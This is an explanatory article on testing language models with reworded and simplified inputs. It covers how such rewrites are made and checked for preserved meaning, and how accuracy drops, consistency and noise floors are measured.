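# Paraphrased and Simplified Input as a Robustness Test for Language Models

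## What is tested when a question is reworded or simplified?

Researchers usually evaluate language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way. In a rewording test, the evaluator rewords a question, trying to preserve its meaning and correct answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

In two published examples, a model changed its label after a small change in wording. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, wrote a sentence by hand and replaced "conference" with "science meeting". An emotion classifier gave the two versions different labels, although both carried the same neutral message. Anschütz, Damaratskaya and colleagues (2025), in *(Dis)improved?!*, took the sentence "Currently, the plant operates on full capacity" from a collection of financial news, where it is labelled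 neutral. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also labelled it neutral, but switched to positive after an automatic simplifier changed "operates" to "works".

The researchers chose both pairs as illustrations, so neither is evidence about models in general. The experiments behind them are larger. In the 2024 work, predictions changed on up to half of the sentences, and in the 2025 work, scores were mostly lower on simplified English.

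### The test and its terms

A *rewrite* is a test input that has been changed with the aim of keeping its meaning; papers often call it a perturbation. A *paraphrase* is a rewrite that uses different words or sentence structure at about the same level of difficulty. A *simplification* is a rewrite meant to be easier to read than the original, with more common words and shorter sentences. Evaluators often check that it is easier with a readability score, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how easy a text is to read. *Plain language* is a style of writing for a broad public, including people with reading difficulties.

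Let x be the original input, x′ the rewrite, y the correct answer and f the model. The evaluator chooses x′ so that y is correct for both versions, then compares f(x) with f(x′). The test depends on x′ being a *valid* rewrite, which means that the original answer is still correct and a reader can still get it from the text. Keeping the correct answer (the "label") the same is called *label preservation*.

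Label preservation depends on the task and is different from preserving meaning. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline changes the place but not the sentiment. Conversely, a faithful simplification keeps a text's topic but changes the correct answer if the task is to rate the text's difficulty. In 2024, Anschütz and colleagues left out tasks of this kind and used only tasks about content, such as topic, emotion and sentiment.

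### Invariance and consistency

The idea predates today's chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed it from software engineering, where testers often examine a program only through its inputs and outputs. The paper's method, CheckList, includes an *invariance test*, which changes the input without changing its correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. It also includes a directional test, for changes that should shift the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

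An invariance test needs no labelled answers, because the tester only compares two predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore use unlabelled airline tweets to test commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's service failed 20.8% of the tests that switched one place name for another, and 10.2% of those that swapped two neighbouring letters. The systems date from 2019 and 2020, so these figures are now only of historical interest, but the method is still used. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's changes for large language models.

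In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) called this expectation *consistency* and defined it more tightly. A model is consistent if it makes non-contradictory predictions for two phrases that mean roughly the same thing. They had models fill the blank at the end of "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and checked whether the models gave the same television network both times.

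Two different answers to a question can both be correct. Both a city and its country can correctly answer a question about a person's birthplace, and Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency only on relations that allow a single correct answer for each subject.

Consistency also does not require the answers to be right. The same experiment included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It was perfectly consistent but correct only 23.1% of the time. Anschütz and colleagues applied the same definition to classification in 2024, so a model passes if it gives both versions the same label, even a wrong one.

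An evaluator therefore has to decide what "answering alike" means. One option is the *accuracy drop*, the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the rewrites. Another is the *prediction change rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes, whether or not either answer is right. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) compare correctness item by item in *FLUKE*, a framework for making small controlled changes to test items. They count a change from wrong to right as a weakness too, reasoning that the model still depends on how the text happened to be written.

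Research on adversarial attacks makes the same comparison for a different purpose. An attacker searches for a wording that makes the model fail, and may use the model's outputs to guide the search. The simplified sentences in the 2024 experiment came from existing collections, whose makers did not know about the models being tested. An ordinary writer could cause failures like these by accident, which makes them more worrying than failures found only after a long search.

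### Kinds of rewrite

Paraphrase and simplification are two of several ways to alter a model's input, and most of these ways change more than the wording. In the table, the simplification example is the factory sentence from 2025, and the other examples come from Otmakhova and colleagues.

| Kind of rewrite | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Billy beat Tommy" → "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | Emphasis, shades of meaning |
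| Simplification | "operates" → "works" | Difficulty, precision, amount of detail |
| Shortening | "The lion saw the fish and it was swimming" → "The lion saw the fish swimming" | Information, ambiguity |
| Informal style | "no pleasure in watching a child suffer" → "no fun seeing a kid suffer" | Tone, apparent setting |
| Dialect (Singlish, a creole English of Singapore) | "He would not say no" → "He dun wan say no" | Grammar, vocabulary and spelling at once; apparent background of the writer |
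| Typing error | "fantastic" → "fantstic" | Little, as long as the word is recognisable |

Some of these rewrites change the meaning or difficulty of the original. The longer lion sentence leaves unclear which animal was swimming, but the shorter one makes it clear, so the rewrite makes it easier for a model to work out what "it" refers to. The Singlish version changes "would not" to something closer to "does not want to". Otmakhova and colleagues also give "suspect" and "doubt" as an example of synonyms, but these are near opposites in some sentences. For example, a detective who suspects that the butler did it does not doubt it. For the classification tasks, the researchers allow for such cases by having people label the changed text without seeing the original label and by dropping items that have become unclear.

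Simplification tends to change a question the most. In the 2024 collections, stronger simplifications sometimes removed part of the original information, and some added an explanation that made the text longer. Simplified language may also replace a name with a more general term or leave it out. If a model fails after a typing error, the misspelling is the most likely cause. If it fails after a heavy simplification, the cause could be the new vocabulary or a missing fact, and the score alone doesn't show which.

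### Where the rewrite goes

It also matters which part of the input the evaluator rewrites. For example, a message built around the factory sentence could have four parts, in this order: an instruction ("Reply with one word from the list."), a question ("What is the sentiment of this news item?"), three answer options (positive, negative, neutral), and the passage ("Currently, the plant operates on full capacity.").

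If the evaluator rewrites only the instruction, for example to "Just give me the word", the test mainly measures whether the model follows instructions. The model may judge the sentiment correctly but put its answer in a sentence, which a strict grader will mark wrong. The researchers in the 2025 experiment had a similar problem. They told the models to name only the topic of a text, but some outputs contained more, so the team removed phrases like "The topic of this snippet is" before scoring.

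Rewording the question, for example as "Is this good or bad news?", tests whether the model recognises the same task in other words. This example is also a faulty rewrite, since it leaves out "neutral". Renaming the options "good", "bad" and "neither" changes the categories themselves, because a reader who would not call the sentence positive might still call it good news. Changing "operates" to "works" in the passage leaves the task unchanged and tests how the model processes the evidence.

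The evaluator can also rewrite the whole message as if another person had written it. This comes closest to real use, but if the answer changes, the evaluator cannot tell which part of the rewrite caused the change.

Results from rewording one part of the input do not carry over to another. Elazar and colleagues varied what is in effect the question, while the 2025 simplification experiment varied the passage and kept one standard prompt for each dataset. Anschütz and colleagues warn about people who enter "prompts or samples in simple language", but the experiment simplified only the samples. Someone who relies on plain language may well do the opposite and paste a complicated article under a very simple request.

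### Why evaluators run these tests

The most practical reason to test reworded questions is reliability. People phrase the same question differently, and they cannot know which phrasing a model handles best. Elazar and colleagues were interested in models as stores of facts, which are attractive because anyone can query them in ordinary language. They are less attractive if the answer depends on choosing "premiered" over "originally aired". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that benchmarks with a single prompt per item give an incomplete view, because overall accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change from one wording to the next.

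Evaluators also suspect that benchmark scores partly reflect familiar wording, because test questions circulate for years and can end up in training data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) examines whether scores reflect reasoning ability or only performance on one wording, and finds that paraphrasing lowers scores while the ranking of models stays fairly stable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) finds stable rankings on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, but less stable ones on two other benchmarks. If the suspicion is right, published scores overstate what a model can do for people who do not write like exam writers.

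The third reason is equal service. Plain language exists for people with low literacy or learning impairments and for people still learning the language. If a model makes more mistakes with such text, these people get a worse product. Anschütz and colleagues regard this as discrimination against people who already struggle to check information online.

These purposes call for different rewrites. Almost any new wording that preserves the meaning can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark, even if no real person would use it. Testing reliability requires wordings that users actually produce. Showing that a model serves some groups worse than others requires text that those groups actually write or read, which an automatic simplifier's output may not resemble.

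### Whose fault is a drop?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when performance falls. For English, Anschütz and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the models. One of them compared 216 simplified texts with their originals and judged that only nine no longer fit their original label, so the team concludes that unfaithful simplification cannot fully explain the drop. They also chose topic and sentiment tasks because losing a minor detail should seldom change the answer.

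There is also a strong case for blaming the rewrite. Anschütz and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2021), who had a machine recast texts in the style of tweets, poetry or the Bible. Human readers found that many of the new texts had a different correct answer, so a model was right to change its prediction for them. To avoid this problem, Anschütz and colleagues used simplifications that people had written or matched by hand, but they concede that even those can contain factual errors and that some labels may have changed. Agrawal and Carpuat (2024), cited in the 2025 work, found that human simplifications could improve a question-answering model's performance, while automatic ones made it worse.

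Results can also change for reasons unrelated to the rewrite or the model's grasp of language. Evaluators often grade free-text answers with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and the judge can make mistakes. Many models also give different answers when the identical input is run again, and this *noise floor* accounts for some of the changes in any comparison.

The factory sentence shows that the effect of even a one-word change can be hard to judge. "Operates" and "works" mean almost the same thing, so anyone who wants a dependable classifier will count the switch to "positive" as an error. But a factory at full capacity is arguably good news in either version. If so, the item was borderline from the start, and the model's first answer may have matched the key only by a narrow margin.

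## How are rewrites made, and how is their meaning checked?

When a model's answer changes after its input is rewritten, an evaluator has to rule out a faulty rewrite before attributing the change to the model. The likely faults depend on how the rewrite was made. Evaluators take simplified texts from professional editors, run automatic simplifiers, prompt a language model for a new version, or use grammar rules to select a change that a model then makes.

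### Texts that editors have simplified

The best-known English collection comes from Newsela, a company that produces reading material for schools. Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles assembled 1,130 of its news articles for *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research* (2015). Professional editors had written four easier versions of each article. The average sentence shrinks from 23 words in the originals to 12 in the easiest versions, and the average article shrinks from 1,152 words to 676.

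The editors write for a particular school grade, so this method gives good control over the reading level but much less over content. One article contains the statement "Slightly more fourth-graders nationwide are reading proficiently compared with a decade ago", and adds that only a third of them read well. The version for fourth grade turns this small rise in the number of good readers into a claim about most children, "Most fourth-graders are better readers than they were 10 years ago", and replaces "only a third" with "few".

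Editors also drop whole sentences. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse Level Factors for Sentence Deletion in Text Simplification*, matched the sentences of 50 Newsela articles by hand to those in the simplified versions. On average, 17.2% of an article's sentences had no counterpart in the middle-school version, and 44.8% had none in the elementary-school version. They counted shortened sentences as kept, so the loss of content is larger than these figures.

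Editors rewrite whole articles, but many tests need pairs of sentences, so sentences have to be matched, and the matching can also go wrong. Xu and colleagues inspected 200 automatically matched pairs from English Wikipedia and its Simple English edition. In 17% of them, the two sentences differed in meaning or overlapped only partly (one pair matched a sentence about soprano ranges with one about the xylophone). In another 33%, the "simple" sentence was no simpler.

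Collections like these usually have no answer key, so in their 2024 experiment Anschütz and colleagues could count changed predictions but not measure accuracy.

### Automatic simplifiers

An evaluator can run an automatic simplifier on any benchmark that has an answer key. Anschütz and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine simplifiers, which fall into three groups.

A lexical simplifier replaces uncommon words with common ones. It leaves the sentence structure alone, so an evaluator can see what changed, but the new word may have a slightly different sense. A syntactic simplifier splits and rearranges long sentences without choosing easier words. Splitting can hide how two clauses relate, for instance when one gives the reason for the other. An end-to-end simplifier is a neural network that rewrites the text and can reword, reorder, delete and explain all at once. This is closest to what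 editors do, but it also makes it hardest to tell what caused a change in the tested model's answer.

Some end-to-end systems accept a target reading level, though they don't always reach it. Agrawal and Carpuat (2024), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, set two such systems to US school grades 5 and 7. The output scored one to two grades higher on a readability formula.

### Prompted and rule-guided rewrites

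Prompting a general language model is the most flexible method, because the evaluator can ask for a paraphrase, a reading level or a single kind of edit, and can tell the model to leave parts of the text unchanged. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms and list every substitution. In reading passages, the model had to keep the words of the correct answer. The list makes the substitutions easy to check, but the paper reports no human check of the rewrites, even though the model also replaced words in MMLU's answer options.

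A model may not produce the rewrite it was asked for. Agrawal and Carpuat asked ChatGPT to rewrite passages for non-native speakers, but the output had the same average grade level as the originals, 10.5. Otmakhova and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one small change at a time and discarded outputs that differed from the original by more characters than expected. People then checked whether the remaining rewrites were fluent and contained the requested change. In most tests they kept 70–90%, so without this check, 10–30% of the rewrites would have been faulty.

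Rule-guided rewriting narrows the model's freedom further. The second method in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* changes sentence structure and tries to keep the words, as follows:

1. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, finds the subject, object and other parts of the main clause.
2. Rules determine which of eight transformations are possible. A sentence qualifies for the passive, for example, if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it", and the main verb is not "have".
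3. If several transformations are possible, the program picks one at random.
4. Llama 3.3 70B carries out the chosen change and leaves subordinate clauses as they were.

If accuracy falls after such a change, vocabulary is an unlikely cause. However, the result may be a sentence that hardly anyone would write. For example, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" became "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" The rules can also change a sentence's meaning. "Every student read one book" meets all the conditions for the passive, but "One book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same book.

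### What a readability score measures

A common readability score is *Flesch Reading Ease*, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Most texts score between 0 and 100, although very short sentences can exceed 100. The table shows the scores for the factory sentence, its automatic simplification and a version made only by deleting words.

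| Version | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Currently, the plant operates on full capacity." | 7 | 14 | 30.5 |
| "Currently, the plant works on full capacity." | 7 | 12 | 54.7 |
| "The plant operates." | 3 | 5 | 62.8 |

The original scores 206.835 − 1.015 × 7 − 84.6 × 2 = 30.5. Replacing "operates" with "works" removes two syllables and raises the score by 24 points. The third version scores highest without using any easier words, because it leaves out the longest word, "capacity". That also removes the only information that could make the sentence good news.

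One word can change the score this much because the sentence is so short. Flesch meant the formula for longer passages, where single words matter less, but deleting long words and long sentences raises the score there too.

In their 2025 experiment, Anschütz and colleagues applied seven simplifiers to three English datasets. One simplifier, a model fine-tuned on medical texts from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, probably made the texts easier to read but changed their meaning. It had the highest Flesch readability score on all three datasets and the lowest scores on both of the team's measures of preserved meaning. On the financial news, it raised the Flesch score from 55 to 73, but an automatic consistency check accepted only 54.5% of its rewrites.

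### How simplifications go wrong

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, measured how often simplified sentences add, lose or change information. They took pairs from Newsela, using only its easiest level, and from Wikilarge, which matches English Wikipedia with the Simple English edition. Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test labelled each pair. In the table, a change is minor if the main idea survives and severe if it does not. The percentages are for the test sets, which contain 400 pairs from Newsela and 359 from Wikilarge. The researchers invented the examples.

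| Type of change | Example | Newsela, minor / severe | Wikilarge, minor / severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | "a trip" → "a trip to Alaska" | 20.2% / 11.1% | 6.3% / 0.3% |
| Deletion | "Yesterday I bought a bagel" → "I bought it" | 40.8% / 42.9% | 18.0% / 3.5% |
| Substitution | "100 cats and 200 dogs" → "200 cats and 200 dogs" | 3.8% / 0.8% | 6.7% / 0.9% |

The Newsela figures overstate the damage to whole articles. Editors often move a fact into a neighbouring sentence, which counts as a loss when sentences are compared in isolation. For a test on single sentences, though, the fact is missing. Some deletions are small but serious. One Wikilarge pair drops the phrase "in the Modified Version" from a rule about book covers, so the rule seems to permit something the original forbids.

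Devaraj and colleagues also labelled the output of five automatic systems. Most of the systems deleted a great deal, and some made substitutions far more often than these occurred in their training data. Access, for example, made minor substitutions in 18.6% of its Wikilarge outputs and severe ones in 8.2%. The researchers conclude that the systems introduced these errors themselves and did not just copy them from the data.

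All five systems are older than today's chatbots, which write more fluently but still lose information. In *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of medical trials. Linguistics students with experience of medical texts then wrote 1,000 questions about information that a patient might miss, each with its answer from the original. Of these questions, 25.9% concerned content that GPT-4 had left out, and the rest concerned content that it had made too vague. In one abstract, GPT-4 changed improved function of an artery in the arm to improved "arm function".

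The simplified abstracts were only about 13% shorter than the originals, so their length alone would have raised little suspicion. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) describes similar risks, citing evidence that language models invent content, lose nuance and change how strongly a text makes a claim. Readers therefore comment on the corpus's simplifications, and experts correct them.

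*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) distinguishes additions that are off topic, additions that contradict the source, and additions that contradict general knowledge. In a robustness test, even a true and relevant addition can spoil an item. If a simplifier adds an explanation that contains the answer, the question becomes easier and the test may miss a weakness in the model.

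### Automatic checks on meaning

Nobody can read every rewrite in a large benchmark, so evaluators use automatic measures. Devaraj and colleagues compared several of these with their crowdworkers' labels. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Measure | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.385 | 0.695 | 0.101 |
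| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 0.400 | 0.748 | 0.125 |
| FactCC (consistency classifier) | 0.311 | 0.418 | 0.165 |
| DAE (check of single grammatical links) | 0.109 | 0.217 | 0.277 |

*Embedding similarity* is the most common check. A neural network turns each text, or each word in it, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. BERTScore compares the texts word by word. It detects deletions well, though hardly better than counting shared words. It is nearly useless for detecting substitutions, because a sentence with 200 cats is almost the same as one with 100 cats, even though the answer to a question might depend on the number.

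*Entailment* is a stricter relation. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The rewrite has added or changed something if the original does not entail it, and has lost something if it does not entail the original. A good paraphrase should pass in both directions, but most simplifications fail the second. For example, "The plant operates on full capacity" entails "The plant operates", but not the other way round. An evaluator who requires only the first direction will accept such simplifications, but will also accept a rewrite that keeps almost none of the original's content.

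A possible compromise is to break the original into single facts and check which ones the rewrite still supports. Trienes and colleagues built a system that works this way. It found lost information more effectively than the open-source language models they prompted, but they still judged that automatic methods could not identify such losses reliably.

*FactCC* is a classifier that labels a text as consistent or inconsistent with its source. Its developers trained it to check news summaries, using examples with deliberately inserted errors. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so a rewrite labelled consistent may still be missing information. The classifier also seems to reject some accurate rewrites. In the 2025 experiment, it rejected about 13% of the rewrites of short news items produced by DISSIM, a simplifier that changes only sentence structure. Anschütz and colleagues left DISSIM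 out of their human review because they believed it could not alter meaning. Either many of these rejections were mistakes, or splitting sentences changes meaning more often than the researchers assumed.

*MeaningBERT* is a model trained to imitate people's ratings of how much meaning a simplification preserves. Its single graded score does not show which fact is missing or whether a question depends on it. Its results can also differ from FactCC's. On the financial news, GPT-4o-mini's simplifications tied for the best FactCC score but ranked fifth of seven on MeaningBERT. The team's human reviewer, who read samples from all three datasets, placed GPT-4o-mini among the three simplifiers that preserved content best. MeaningBERT may have given lower scores to freer wording here.

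LLM judges are an alternative to these older tools, but a high rating from one is poor evidence that a particular rewrite is valid. In *German4All* (2025), a dataset of German paraphrases at different reading levels, people corrected machine-written texts, and four language models rated how well the same texts preserved content. As expected, the ratings were lower where people had to correct information, but the correlations were weak, between −0.05 and −0.27.

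### Checks by human readers

People can notice a changed number or a missing condition, but they do not always agree on what counts as a change. Devaraj and colleagues measured agreement among crowdworkers on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions, although the last figure may be low partly because substitutions were rare. Legal texts are even harder to judge. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which assesses whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, softened its rating scale because most annotators were reluctant to call two sentences equivalent.

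Ratings also don't show whether a reader can still get a particular answer from the text. To test this, Agrawal and Carpuat took 60 passages from *Guardian* articles in a collection for learners of English, with three multiple-choice questions for each. Every passage came in 11 versions: the original, one simplified by a person, and nine simplified by automatic systems. The researchers collected one answer for each question and version, 1,980 in all, from 112 native English speakers. Readers could also choose a fifth option, that the passage did not support the question or its answers.

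Readers answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on the original passages, 77.2% on the human simplifications and 76.1% on the best system's output. These gaps are small, since two percentage points is about four of the 180 questions. Readers scored 74.4% on the versions from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), but only 20.5% on those from a system called Keep it Simple. That system had cut the passages from 137 words to 74 on average, and its output scored as easier than the originals on a readability formula. SimplifyText, one of the simplifiers in the 2025 experiment, uses the same approach as Keep it Simple.

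Agrawal and Carpuat stress that even for the best system, readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable. Readers also marked 12–14% of the questions on human-written texts as unanswerable. The researchers found that many of these questions required difficult inferences. The rate for most systems was between 14% and 17%, so simplification probably accounts for only a small part of it.

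The questions also make simplification look safer than it is. Their writers intended them to be answerable at every difficulty level in the collection, so they cover only facts that the human simplifier kept. This partly explains the high score on the human version. The experiment shows that good simplifiers usually preserve the facts a careful editor would keep, but a benchmark written without a simpler version in mind may include questions about anything in the passage.

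Agrawal and Carpuat tried to replace the human readers with a question-answering model. Its results ranked the systems much as people had (a correlation of 0.84), but it could not separate systems of similar quality. Using a model this way is also circular in a robustness test, which is meant to find out whether new wording confuses models. If the question-answering model fails on a rewrite, the evaluator cannot tell whether the rewrite lost the information or its wording confused the model.

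### Why a topic survives when a detail does not

A text usually contains many clues to its topic. If a report on a football match mentions teams, goals and a stadium, a reader can still tell that it is about sport after two of these are removed. But the answer to a comprehension question may depend on a single number.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much more likely a rewrite can be to make a question unanswerable than to hide the topic. Suppose a rewrite keeps each fact with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If any one of five facts is enough to reveal the topic, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A question that needs two particular facts has a 1 − 0.8², or 36%, chance of becoming unanswerable. Real losses are not independent, because editors try to keep what matters most, but this protects the topic even more.

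The medical abstracts fit this account. Of the questions that Trienes and colleagues collected about missing information, 41.7% concerned the methods section and 3.5% the conclusions. A reader of a simplified abstract will probably learn what the trial studied and found, but may not learn how many patients took part or what dose they received.

Sentiment lies somewhere in between. A long review repeats its opinion, but the sentiment of a short news item may depend on one phrase, such as "full capacity" in the factory sentence. Errors matter even more in exam questions without a passage, because leaving out "not" or "least" can change which option is correct, and no other sentence restores the meaning.

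A rewrite can therefore be valid for one question and invalid for another. One of Agrawal and Carpuat's passages describes a program that would use drones to inspect pipelines, telephone lines and bridges. The human-written simplification leaves out the pipelines. A topic classifier should give both versions the same label, and readers can still answer the test question, which mentions only bridges and telephone lines. But the simplified passage would not contain the answer to a question about pipelines.

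## How is a drop in performance measured?

Even when every rewrite is valid, the same set of answers can yield a small drop or a large one, depending on the formula. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with one rewrite. A model answers both versions of every question, with these results:

| | Right on the rewrite | Wrong on the rewrite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 760 | 60 | 820 |
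| Wrong on the original | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, a net loss of 40 correct answers. Of the model's answers, 60 change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so correctness changes on 80 questions, twice the net loss.

### Drops and changes

In the next table, A is the accuracy on the originals, A′ the accuracy on the rewrites and n the number of questions.

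| Measure | Formula | Result here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | A − A′ | 4 points | How many fewer questions in 100 does the model get right? |
| Relative drop | (A − A′) ÷ A | 4.9% | What share of the original score disappears? |
| Correctness change rate | (losses + gains) ÷ n | 8% | How often does the wording decide whether the answer is right? |
| Prediction change rate | (items with a different answer) ÷ n | 8–24% | How often does a user get a different answer? |

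When a weak model and a strong model lose the same number of points, the relative drop is larger for the weak model. A fall from 30% to 26% is only four points, but it is 13% of the original score. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, that fall also removes four of the model's five points above guessing.

The first table isn't enough to calculate the prediction change rate, because it doesn't show how often the model gave two different wrong answers to the same question. The rate would be 11% if the model did so on 30 of the 160 questions it got wrong both times, and 24% if it did so on all 160.

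A low prediction change rate can be a sign of a poor model. The baseline of Elazar and colleagues, for example, was perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of the weakest had identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, probably because they chose the same option each time. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency). Larger models showed the opposite pattern (0.79).

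The accuracy drop has the opposite weakness. If the model in the example had lost 40 questions and gained 40, its drop would be zero, even though rewording would still have changed the result on 8% of the questions. An evaluator therefore needs both the net drop and the numbers of questions lost and gained.

### Testing the drop

*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, estimates whether chance could explain a drop. It uses only the questions whose correctness changed. If rewording made no difference on average, losses and gains should be about equally common. With b losses and c gains, the formula without a continuity correction (an adjustment for small samples) is:

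χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of at least 20 less than once in 100,000 times.

The test suits paired data, in which the same questions appear in both versions. A test that treated the two sets of answers as separate samples would give a value of only 5 for the same accuracies, because it would assume that success on the original is unrelated to success on the rewrite. If that were true, correctness would change on about 321 questions, but it changed on only 80 because most questions are easy or hard for the model in either wording. Pairing removes this shared variation, which narrows the 95% confidence interval for the drop from 0.5–7.5 points to 2.3–5.7 points.

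A statistically significant drop can still be very small. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, synonym substitution lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU by 0.9 points. The paper marks this drop as highly significant, which is possible because MMLU supplied almost 16,000 questions. But the model scored only 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would achieve. McNemar's test also cannot show whether the model or the rewrite caused the losses, so someone has to read the changed questions to find out.

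### Several rewrites of each question

Testing a model on K versions of a benchmark gives K accuracies, A₁ to A_K, which an evaluator can summarise in several ways. In the results below, the original and the rewrite from the example count as two versions.

| Measure | Formula | Result here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (A₁ + … + A_K) ÷ K | 80% | How well does the model do with a typical wording? |
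| Accuracy on the worst version | Lowest of A₁ to A_K | 78% | How badly can one choice of wording turn out? |
| Worst-case accuracy | (Items right on all K versions) ÷ n | 76% | How many questions can the model answer in every wording tested? |
| Spread | Highest − lowest of A₁ to A_K | 4 points | How much does the score depend on the choice of wording? |

Some evaluators report the standard deviation of the K accuracies instead of the spread, and the XParaCon metric is also based on this standard deviation. Worst-case accuracy is the strictest measure because a model fails a question if it fails any version of it, and that version can differ from question to question. Adding a version can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so two worst-case accuracies are comparable only if they use the same number of versions.

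*On Robustness and Reliability* reports how many different answers a model gave to a question as the researchers added paraphrases. The count rose, which they took as support for the quality of the paraphrases. They overlooked that the count cannot fall when a paraphrase is added, and that faulty paraphrases would raise it too.

Evaluators began to use many wordings systematically around 2024. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks. People removed the faulty versions, which left well over 100 per task. The researchers tested each instruction on 100 examples and proposed three measures for different users:

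- *Maximum performance* is the accuracy with the best instruction. It suits a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product.
- *Average performance* is the mean over all instructions. It suits a company that wants to describe a new model fairly.
- The *combined score* is maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)). It suits someone choosing a model for many tasks, where both peak performance and reliability matter.

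On a rhyming task, the model Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 74% with its best instruction but only 17% on average. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. Chance usually inflates the best of many scores on 100 examples, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the best instruction on new examples.

Running 100 instructions on a whole benchmark costs 100 times as much as a normal evaluation. To reduce the cost, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, which works as follows:

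1. The evaluator runs a small, balanced sample of the possible combinations of instruction and question.
2. A statistical model estimates a value θᵢ for how well each instruction works and a value βⱼ for how hard each question is. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
3. The model predicts the results of the combinations that the evaluator did not run.
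4. Real and predicted results together give an estimated accuracy for each instruction, and so the distribution of accuracies.

On MMLU, this method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 instructions with as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. Polo and colleagues suggest treating the 5% quantile, the score that only one instruction in 20 falls below, as what a user without prompting experience might get. They treat the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve.

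PromptEval suits reworded instructions better than reworded questions. It estimates how good an instruction is from results on many questions, but a paraphrase of a question can be used only for that question. Its formula also assumes that a better instruction raises the chance of success on every question. It can therefore estimate a spread in scores, but it is poorly suited to finding which questions a model fails because of a new wording.

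*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in correctness into variation between questions, which reflects difficulty, and variation between versions of the same question. If a model answers a question correctly on a share p of its versions, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.5 for the 80 questions whose correctness changed and 0 or 1 for all the others, so the average variance within questions is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. Average accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Wording therefore accounts for 0.02 ÷ 0.16, or 12.5%, of the variance.

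This percentage is the share of variance that comes from wording, which is different from the share of answers that changed (8%). It also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If a model finds nearly all of them equally easy, the few changes caused by wording can make up most of the variance that remains.

### The noise floor

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a test can show a drop in performance even when wording has no effect. This drop is the noise floor. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, regardless of the wording or its other attempts. The chance that it answers all five versions of a question correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An evaluator who compared this worst-case accuracy with the ordinary accuracy of 90% would report a loss of 31 points, although wording made no difference. For a fair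 comparison, the evaluator would also run the original wording five times and count the questions that the model gets right every time, which in this case is also 59%.

The evaluator has to measure this floor separately, because they can't infer it from average accuracy. A second model might always answer the same 90% of the questions correctly and always fail on the rest. Its average accuracy would also be 90%, but its score over five runs would stay at 90%.

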